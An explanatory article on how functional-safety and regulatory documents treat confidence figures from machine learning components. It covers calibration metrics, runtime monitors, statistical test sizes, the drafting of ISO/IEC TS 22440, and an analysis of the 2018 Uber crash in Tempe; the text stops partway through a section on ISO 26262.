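# How assurance standards treat confidence reporting from machine learning components

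## What a confidence figure is and how it can be tested

Many machine learning components (parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on examples) give each output a figure for how likely it is to be right. A camera system at a parking garage, for instance, might read an arriving car's plate as M KL 4071 with a figure of 93%. In *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?*, an introduction on the website of the German technology company IABG, Kulaga explains that the driver needs no ticket when the figure is high, but takes a paper ticket when it is low because the plate is dirty or foreign.

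The arrangement works only if the confidence figures are reliable. If the system gives high figures to misread plates, drivers have trouble at the pay machine, and if it gives low figures to plates it has read correctly, drivers collect tickets they did not need. These errors are a nuisance in a garage, but the same arrangement can decide whether a drone continues a landing or hands control to a person, and whether a car acts on a road sign it may have misread. People who write assurance standards, which explain how to show with evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, have therefore begun to set out what they expect of such figures. Medical device regulators and the European Union's lawmakers have also written relevant rules.

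### Three things called confidence

The word "confidence" has three meanings in these documents, and a requirement about one of them is easily mistaken for a requirement about another.

*Output confidence* is a figure or phrase that a component attaches to one output as an estimate of how likely that output is to be right, such as the 93% on the plate. The component gives a separate estimate for each car.

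A *performance interval* shows how precisely a test has measured average accuracy. Suppose the garage operator tries the reader on 1,000 cars and it gets 950 plates right. The measured accuracy is 95%, but another 1,000 cars would have given a slightly different number. Statisticians express this variation as a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 10,000 cars and the same accuracy, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide. However narrow it gets, the interval describes the average over all cars and gives no information about the muddy plate now at the barrier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses this kind of confidence in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), where it describes 95% intervals around the accuracy of a diagnostic device.

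*Assurance confidence* is how strongly an assessor believes the main claim of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster who announces a sunny day. If one in 20 such announcements has been wrong in the past, 95% is a fair measure of trust in the forecaster's method. That trust is separate from any probability in the forecast itself. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes much the same distinction. If a safety claim contains a number, such as a failure rate, confidence reflects doubt about that number, but if the claim is absolute ("the system has no faults"), confidence is a separate, subjective probability that the claim is true.

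Confidence in an assurance case is hard to quantify. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, assuming that the components were independent and that all seven had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work on real cases and found a preference for non-numerical methods such as review by colleagues, deliberate searches for reasons a claim might fail, and checklists.

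One safety file for the garage could contain "95%" in all three senses, and none of them would follow from the others. A plate reader with a very narrow performance interval may still attach worthless figures to individual plates. Some documents use more than one sense. TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety from the two main international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2024), uses "confidence" for the strength of a network's output in a clause on detecting faults during operation. Three clauses later, it uses the word for a statistical interval on the maximum error. Both uses are correct, but the reader has to work out from context which one applies. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification (DIN, 2024), has separate clauses headed "Statistical confidence", "Calibration" and "Overconfidence".

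### Where the figure comes from

In a classifier, a component that picks one answer from a fixed list, output confidence usually comes from the softmax function. The network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ candidate answers, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\text{share of candidate } k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

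The largest share becomes the confidence figure. If the candidates for one character on the plate are 8, B and 3, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula doesn't use any record of past errors, and the shares add up to 100% even if the car in front of the camera has no plate.

Ensembles take more work because developers train several networks for the same task and run all of them on each input. They treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that takes less work. It runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Developers can also build a separate estimator. ISO/IEC give the example of a simpler second network that learns, from the first network's outputs and a set of labelled cases, to predict how far to trust each output. A language model can include a percentage or a hedging phrase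 in its answer. Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a set of candidate answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

These methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty. Mud on a plate may hide a digit completely, and more training photographs would not reveal it. Engineers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. If a clean plate comes from a country missing from the training set, the image contains all the information but the model lacks the knowledge to use it. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. Kulaga warns that the border between the two is often blurred. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that read uncertainty directly off a network's output mostly capture noise in the data, whereas dropout and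 ensembles typically approximate missing knowledge. A softmax figure could therefore reflect uncertainty from mud quite well but uncertainty from unfamiliar foreign plates badly. An assessor who knows only that a component "outputs a confidence" does not know which kind of uncertainty it covers.

### Calibration

Whatever the method, there is an obvious test: compare the figures with what happened. A component is *calibrated* when its stated confidence agrees with observed frequency, so that of 100 outputs given 80%, about 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

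$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the component's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence attached. Nobody can check this condition directly. Confidence varies continuously, and a test set may contain exactly one output at 83.217%. Testers therefore sort the outputs into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare averages within each bin. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

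$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For each bin $B_m$, the tester takes the gap between the share of correct outputs and the average confidence, then weights it by the bin's share of all $n$ outputs. The score is the sum of these weighted gaps, and a perfect score is zero.

Averaging can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose one bin contains 100 outputs at 71% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 outputs at 79%, of which 70 are right. Each group is off by nine points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Errors in small groups also have little effect on the ECE. If 980 of 1,000 outputs sit in perfectly calibrated bins and the remaining 20, alone in the top bin at 99% confidence, are right only half the time, the ECE is just under 0.01. Yet a component that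 acts without human review whenever its confidence exceeds 98% would act on only those 20 outputs, and half of them would be wrong. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.49 in this example.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number that the developers choose on held-out data. Dividing the scores of 4, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in "8" from 84% to 63%, but the answer is still "8". *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that, in general, the procedure leaves accuracy unchanged. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were badly overconfident, and temperature scaling removed much of the problem. They tested image and document classifiers of that time, so applying their finding to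 present systems would require new measurements.

The correction also assumes that later data will resemble the data the developers used to choose the scaling number. A *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use, can undo the correction even if the component hasn't changed. Calibration error is therefore always measured for a component on a particular set of data, and a standard that sets a limit for it without naming the data is incomplete.

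### Two calibrated models, one of them useful

A more basic gap in calibration is that it does not measure how well confidence figures separate more reliable outputs from less reliable ones. For example, two models might each process 1,000 cases and get 800 right. Model A attaches 80% confidence to every output. Model B attaches 95% to 700 outputs, of which 665 are right, and 45% to the other 300, of which 135 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because the confidence attached to each group of outputs matches the share of those outputs that are right.

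Suppose a person has time to check 300 of the 1,000 outputs. With Model A, the person has no reason to pick one output over another, and a random 300 will contain about 60 of the 200 errors. With Model B, the person checks the 300 outputs marked 45% and finds 165 errors. About 140 errors remain with Model A and 35 with Model B.

Model B's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, a property called *discrimination* that Model A lacks. Any model can be calibrated without discrimination if it always states its average success rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes such a model as "perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative". A manufacturer could therefore meet a requirement for calibrated confidence alone with a figure that never changes.

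The *Brier score* picks up the difference. For each output it takes the confidence $p_i$, subtracts 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all outputs, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad y_i = 1 \text{ if right, } 0 \text{ if wrong}$$

For the two models this gives

$$\text{BS}_A = 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

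$$\text{BS}_B = \frac{665 \times 0.05^2 + 35 \times 0.95^2 + 135 \times 0.55^2 + 165 \times 0.45^2}{1000} = 0.1075$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Confidence attached | 80% on all | 95% on 700, 45% on 300 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Errors found by checking 300 outputs | about 60 | 165 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1075 |

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into components that are now standard, a history that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces. In the notation of Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, the split is

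$$\text{BS} = \text{MCB} - \text{DSC} + \text{UNC}$$

MCB is miscalibration, DSC is discrimination, and UNC is the score of a forecaster who always states the average success rate. In the example, both models have a UNC of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and an MCB of zero. Model A has no discrimination, so its score is 0.16. Model B's discrimination of 0.0525 accounts for the whole difference between the two models' scores.

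Overstating confidence worsens this score on average. If Model A attached 95% to every output while being right 80% of the time, its score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.1825. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if only the true probability gives the best average score. However, Brier scores do not compare well across tasks. A model that is right 99% of the time and attaches 99% to every output scores 0.0099, far better than Model B, even though its confidence figures show no discrimination between right and wrong outputs. A report therefore needs to give the score's components along with the total.

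Practitioners often report the ECE for calibration and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for discrimination. For confidence figures, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher figure than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Model A's AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, and Model B's is about 0.83. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that the ECE and AUC have no common scale, so nobody can tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. The split Brier score measures calibration and discrimination in the same unit.

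Resin shows that the trade-off also occurs in trained systems. He re-examines a 2022 experiment in which Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated seven image classifiers by histogram binning, which replaces each figure with the success frequency in its bin. They left out the usual step of rescaling the class probabilities to add up to one. On CIFAR-100, a test set of small images in 100 categories, the miscalibration component fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (Resin multiplies all scores by 100). Judged by calibration alone, this was the best method of those compared. But accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865. The calibration gain also depends on how calibration is defined. It holds when each category is assessed separately, but the same method shows a large miscalibration under a stricter definition that takes all the class probabilities together. If the law required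 only a low calibration error, a developer could have shipped the less accurate classifier and been certified on the basis of its better calibration result.

### What force a document has

Institutions set out their demands for these figures in documents that vary widely in how binding they are. A statute such as the EU AI Act is binding, and companies must comply with each provision from the date it starts to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes a law that applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The rules start in December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

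European standards organisations write harmonised standards, and the European Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to conform with the parts of the law it covers. A company that takes another route must demonstrate conformity itself. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was cited in October 2026. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

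Other standards have no such link to EU law, and companies follow them because a customer or regulator expects it or a contract requires it. ISO publishes several types of document below the full International Standard. A *technical specification* covers work that is still developing or that cannot yet get full agreement. A *publicly available specification* meets an urgent need, and within six years ISO either converts it into a standard or withdraws it. A *technical report* such as TR 5469 describes the state of the art and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot "comply" with it in the ordinary sense.

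In a standard, the verb shows whether a provision is mandatory. "Shall" marks a requirement. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2004), "should" marks a course of action that is "preferred but not necessarily required". Regulators' guidance works similarly. The FDA states that its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties unless it cites a law or regulation, and that "should" means recommended. A manufacturer may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law, although the FDA also decides whether the device may be sold.

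## Industrial functional safety: confidence as a signal for a runtime monitor

Many machines have a separate system that protects people when something goes wrong. If someone walks into the working area of a robot arm, a sensor detects the person and a controller stops the arm. *Functional safety* is the field concerned with such systems. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies to all industries. The IEC sells the text, but TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI in functional safety, quotes its main definitions. Anyone can read that report in an identical reprint, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

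### Safety functions and learned components

In IEC 61508 terms, the robot arm is the equipment under control. Stopping it when someone comes near is a *safety function*, one that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in response to a specific hazardous event. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, give the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. Each safety function has a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and a higher level requires a lower probability of failure.

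A safety function can fail because a part wears out at random or because its design contains a mistake, such as a software bug. IEC 61508 calls the second kind a *systematic failure*. It follows deterministically from its cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes it. Engineers try to prevent such failures by controlling how people specify, write, review and test the software.

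A neural network that recognises people in camera images fits badly into this scheme. Nobody has written down what a person looks like in pixels, so a reviewer has no specification to check the network against. Its errors are systematic, since the same image normally produces the same wrong answer, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and that engineers still dispute the use of statistics to evaluate safety-related software. Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright, according to ISO/IEC.

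TR 5469 deals with this by sorting AI technology into three classes. The existing standards can be applied unchanged to Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to reach the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published TR 5469. One component can contain technology from several classes. The C++ libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

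A separate scale describes how a system uses AI. Level A1 covers AI inside a safety system that can make automated decisions, and A2 covers AI inside a safety system that cannot, for example because it only supplies diagnostics. The remaining levels run from development tools down to AI that has no effect on the safety function. ISO/IEC add that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change if safety depends on it. This matters for a confidence figure, which can determine whether the robot stops even though it may look like a diagnostic.

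Where existing standards are not enough, ISO/IEC divide the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it, and processing inputs into outputs. For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, then methods for achieving them, then criteria for accepting the result. The possible criteria include "limits for estimated uncertainties". Such a limit belongs in a wider argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an assurance case is one way to present that argument.

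### Output confidence in clause 10.2.2

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes ways to build a system so that an error by the learned component does not cause harm. Designers can restrict the component to a range of safe actions, or run several different components and compare their answers. They can also add a simpler backup, such as a conventional controller or a power cut, and a *runtime monitor* that switches to it when something looks wrong (Clause 10.2.2).

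Output confidence is only one of several possible triggers for a runtime monitor. The monitor can also flag inputs to the component that differ from the training data. Simple limits on each input value are unlikely to catch all of these, because an image can be unusual even though every pixel is within its normal range. The monitor can also check whether the output stays within known safe boundaries, or use signals from inside the network, such as neuron activity or a measure of uncertainty.

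ISO/IEC call confidence a useful signal but add that it "requires careful calibration to a probability". They also warn that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". This can happen when inputs are far outside the training data, or when familiar inputs are changed slightly, including by an attacker trying to fool the network. As an alternative or addition, they mention uncertainty wrappers, which assess the quality of each decision.

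The clause ends with four points for developers of monitors:

- which faults of the AI component the monitor detects
- how those faults show themselves during operation
- how different monitors perform against benchmarks
- which intervention gets around the fault and the hazards it could cause

For a camera that watches the robot's working area, a relevant fault would be failing to detect a crouching worker. A confidence monitor can catch this fault only if the network reports low confidence when it occurs. If the network reports an empty area with 99.9% confidence, the monitor will not intervene. The monitor must also act early enough, because a heavy arm takes a moment to stop. ISO/IEC note that a monitor for a moving system has to act while the system can still reach a safe state.

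Handing control to a person is not always a safe fallback. In an ISO/IEC example, a driver who does not know about black ice cannot understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

If the monitor uses AI, developers have to consider how independent it is from the component it monitors. A network's own confidence has little independence, because the same learned parameters produce both the answer and the confidence figure. Whatever makes the network miss the crouching worker may also make it report high confidence that nobody is there.

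A simple switch that stops the arm when confidence falls below a threshold does not need calibrated scores. If developers change every score by a rule that preserves their order, so that 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.8 becomes 0.95, they can move the threshold to match and the arm will stop in the same cases. The switch does need discrimination, which means low scores for wrong outputs and high scores for right ones. Calibration becomes essential when the safety argument relies on the number itself, for example when developers claim that outputs scored at 99.9% are wrong only once in 1,000 times.

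Clause 10.2.2 specifies no calibration metric, tolerable calibration error or test data. Like the rest of this informative report, it imposes no duty. But Ladkin adds that courts and other outside organisations treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be. A manufacturer that relied on raw softmax figures might therefore have to explain why it ignored a published warning.

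### What a monitor leaves undetected

Safety engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a *demand*. In the robot cell, a demand occurs whenever someone enters the working area. Suppose the camera component misses the person on 1% of demands, and the monitor catches 90% of those misses and stops the arm. The share of demands on which both fail is

$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.001$$

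Of 10,000 people who enter, the component misses 100. The monitor catches 90 of these misses, and the arm keeps moving for the other 10. The arrangement is attractive because an unreliable component and an imperfect monitor together achieve a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

However, the 90% catch rate is hard to establish. The 10,000 entries produce only 100 misses for testing the monitor. If it catches 90 of them, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 83% to 94%. Even if the component's 1% error rate were known exactly, the combined failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7 in 1,000.

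The figure also depends on which errors the testers counted. *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (Chambers, 2023) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and a contributor to TR 5469, described a similar problem with conventional sensors. He had refused to accept a figure for diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that a diagnostic detects, because the diagnostic covered only errors in data transmission, while the actual problem was drift in the sensor's readings. Similarly, a confidence monitor that catches 90% of misses in blurred images may catch far fewer in sharp images of unfamiliar scenes.

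Suppose people in dark overalls, who did not appear in the training data, begin to make up 2% of entries. The component misses 20% of them, and since it is confident in these errors, the monitor catches only 30%. Performance on everyone else stays the same. The combined failure rate becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \times 0.70 \approx 0.0038$$

A small new group has raised the rate from 1 to almost 4 in 1,000.

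False alarms limit how strict the monitor can be. If it checks the area once a second, it makes 28,800 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 checks gave a false alarm, the arm would stop needlessly about three times per shift. Operators can reduce these stops by lowering the confidence the monitor requires, but the monitor will then miss more people.

Calibration cannot replace these measurements, because it concerns the error rate among all outputs with a given confidence, while the safety function requires a low error rate *when a person is present*. These rates can differ greatly when hazardous events are rare. Suppose someone is in the working area at one check in 10,000. A component that reports "empty" with 99.99% confidence at every check misses every person, yet it is perfectly calibrated because it is right 99.99% of the time.

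### How many trials a claim needs

Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469 covers statistical evidence about the whole component. A trained network may be deterministic, but its possible inputs are so numerous and varied that engineers usually describe its performance with statistics. According to TR 5469, testing cannot give a hard upper bound on the error rate, but it can give a statistical interval for the maximum error on a given distribution of inputs. TR 5469 suggests using this evidence to help justify Class II and Class III technology, which is slightly inconsistent with its statement that no adequate methods for Class III are known.

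The simplest case is a test without any failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that such a clean run would have a probability of at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

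The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. The 95% refers to the test evidence, not to the component's confidence in its outputs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
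| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

To confirm that camera and monitor together fail less than once in 1,000 demands, the factory would need about 3,000 entries without a failure. A system that is only slightly better than required would probably fail at least once in that many entries. The chance of no failures is 22% if the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and only 74% if it is 1 in 10,000.

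The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same person in the same light, they are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The result applies only to the tested network. Ladkin cites work by the computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues on networks whose behaviour depends on the order of their training data. A retrained network may therefore behave differently even if the developers add no new data.

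The same arithmetic applies to testing a claimed confidence of 99.9%. If testers collect 3,000 independent outputs with that figure and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that such outputs have an error rate below 1 in 1,000. But a perfectly calibrated component would average three errors in a sample of that size and have only a 5% chance of making none. The zero-failure test therefore mostly passes components that are more accurate than their stated confidence.

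Checking whether 99.9% is accurate, and not just safe to rely on, takes more data. To estimate an error rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, testers need about 15,000 outputs reported at 99.9% confidence. If only one output in ten is reported at that confidence, they must label about 150,000 cases. A claimed 80% matters less for safety, and checking it to within five percentage points takes only about 250 outputs.

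A low expected calibration error cannot replace this test. If outputs reported with 99.9% confidence are right only 99% of the time, they are wrong ten times as often as reported, but they add at most 0.009 to that error.

All these results hold only if the test data resemble the data encountered in use, which ISO/IEC call a key assumption. Elsewhere in their report, they list ordinary ways this assumption can fail, such as seasonal changes, unexpected input from operators and new sensors. Running more trials on the old data would not reveal such a failure.

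ISO/IEC also suggest that events which are unlikely but would do great harm should appear more often in the data, in proportion to their risk. Suppose the testers raise the share of people in dark overalls from 2% to 20%. If the camera component misses 20% of this group and 1% of everyone else, it misses 4.8% of people in the test, compared with about 1.4% in the factory. The test is better at finding a dangerous weakness, but its raw error rate no longer describes normal operation. Measured calibration shifts for the same reason, so testers have to weight the results back to the real mix before they compare stated confidence with observed frequency.

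### Ladkin's criticism

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objects to the picture of AI behind TR 5469. In that picture, as he reads it, a learned model holds knowledge about some domain and a conventional algorithm queries it. This describes some systems well, but Ladkin argues that it does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems.

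In NASA experiments in the 1990s, pilots flew an MD-11 aircraft using only differences in engine thrust. They gave their usual steering inputs, and a neural network translated these into thrust commands. Such a network is part of the control loop and outputs engine commands, whereas the report's example of an output is a prediction. A wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin therefore rejects the statement that the algorithm "does not play a functional safety role" and concludes that the report's considerations do not, as they stand, apply to adaptive control.

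The objection is weaker against the published report. Ladkin quotes passages that differ from it, probably because they come from a draft. The sentence about the algorithm's role is missing from the corresponding published passage. The published text also distinguishes between a model and its parameters, and says that the parameters often contain the safety-relevant knowledge. A learned controller fits that description much better. Ladkin also argues that any safety function would have to sit between the controller and the actuators. Clause 10.2.3 describes such a design, in which a conventional function limits the output of an "intelligent control".

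The example of adaptive control shows a limit of clause 10.2.2, although Ladkin does not discuss output confidence. A reading of "empty" or "person present" is either right or wrong, so testers can compare the reported confidence with how often such readings are right. But a thrust command may be slightly too strong, or acceptable in one situation and dangerous a second later. Someone would have to define what counts as a correct command before calibrating a confidence figure for it.

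Ladkin's paper appears to have no published reply. In an earlier message, Kindermann gave the report the modest purpose of providing a common language, which AI specialists and safety specialists had found they needed. The report "doesn't give a clear metric for expected integrity", in Kindermann's words as Chambers reproduces them. The message answers a complaint that the report settles too little, but not a complaint that its common language describes some systems wrongly.

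### The drafts of ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC are now writing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report with requirements. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, explains that existing cross-industry safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for companies to adopt. The work now has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is drafting the series, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for the guidance part.

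Part 1 would contain the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, lists its scope as terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. TR 5469 covers largely the same subjects. Since the scope includes architectures, Part 1 could include "shall" clauses on the monitor and its fallback. The published scope statements do not mention output confidence or calibration, so it is unclear whether "careful calibration" will become a requirement or how it would be tested.

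The discussion in late 2025 pointed more towards development processes than numerical limits. Before a meeting in Sydney that October, Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, named requirements management, configuration management and "solid proof of validity of the concept" as the work's direction. Developers might have to show why a confidence monitor suits their system rather than meet a fixed limit on calibration error.

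The series was still in draft in mid-2026. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April. Reynolds & Moore's webinar for engineers, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, was still based on a draft at the end of June, and its agenda included the future direction of Part 1. Part 1 will be voluntary even after publication.

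## Road vehicles and aircraft: uncertainty as a source of safety requirements

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recordings and found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the vehicle hit her. However, the system never classified her as a pedestrian and did not slow down in response to her.

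### The last six seconds in Tempe

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
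| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, collision imminent |

The predictions went wrong because of how the software combined two kinds of information. It gave most objects a goal based on their class, so it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it discarded them and treated the woman as a new object. It then had no speed for her and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class stayed the same long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted that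 she would travel along the road, although she was walking across it. Because the software did not give pedestrians a goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, it could have predicted her path only from her earlier positions, which required continually classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, a delay called *action suppression*, because the company was concerned about false alarms. During that second, in which the SUV covered about 19 metres, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert. Afterwards the system could not prevent the crash within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an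 impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been watching a television show on a phone, began steering 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. From the SUV's speed of about 20 metres per second, a full stop within these limits takes roughly 42 metres. The SUV was that far from the woman about 2.3 seconds before impact. For the SUV to stop in time, any warning sign in the data had to trigger braking before then.

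### What a calibrated confidence could have exposed

The published timeline contains classes but no confidence figures. Suppose that 4.2 seconds before impact the classifier had reported 45% for vehicle, 30% for other, 15% for bicycle and 10% for pedestrian. Software that used only the top class would still have predicted the object's path as if it were a vehicle. A confidence output would therefore have helped only if Uber had also changed the software that received it, for example to use all four figures and slow the SUV in case the object was a pedestrian.

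The switching between classes was a warning that required no calibration to use. A monitor that counted the changes could have triggered a slowdown before the 2.3-second mark. It might also have been more reliable than the classifier's confidence scores, which could have been high for the wrong class when the sight was rare, such as a person pushing a bicycle.

Calibration would have been more revealing for the predicted paths. Right after a change of class, the software had no history to use, so it defaulted to "not moving". If Uber had attached a confidence figure to each path and compared it with where the object actually went, testing could have exposed this weakness, but only if predictions made right after a change of class were examined separately. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 predictions follow a stable classification and are right 98% of the time, while the other 500 follow a change of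 class and are right 60% of the time. A component that assigns 96% confidence to every prediction is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it overstates its accuracy by 36 percentage points in the 500 cases that follow a change of class.

A confidence figure could not have revealed the missing goal so easily. If software divides 100% among the paths it can generate, it assigns no probability to any path missing from that list. Uber had other ways to find this gap. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, which their training had prepared them for.

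Action suppression was a different kind of failure, because by then the system had correctly predicted a collision. The system held back braking for one second in every emergency, regardless of the prediction's confidence. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

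According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. None of these changes required a confidence figure. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case it already knew. The new software also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much each repair contributed.

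### Faults, insufficiencies and AI elements

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Tempe is therefore a poor fit for ISO 26262, the older of the two main safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety and deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images or a program that crashes. At Tempe, the software that discarded the woman's history was working as its developers had designed it to.

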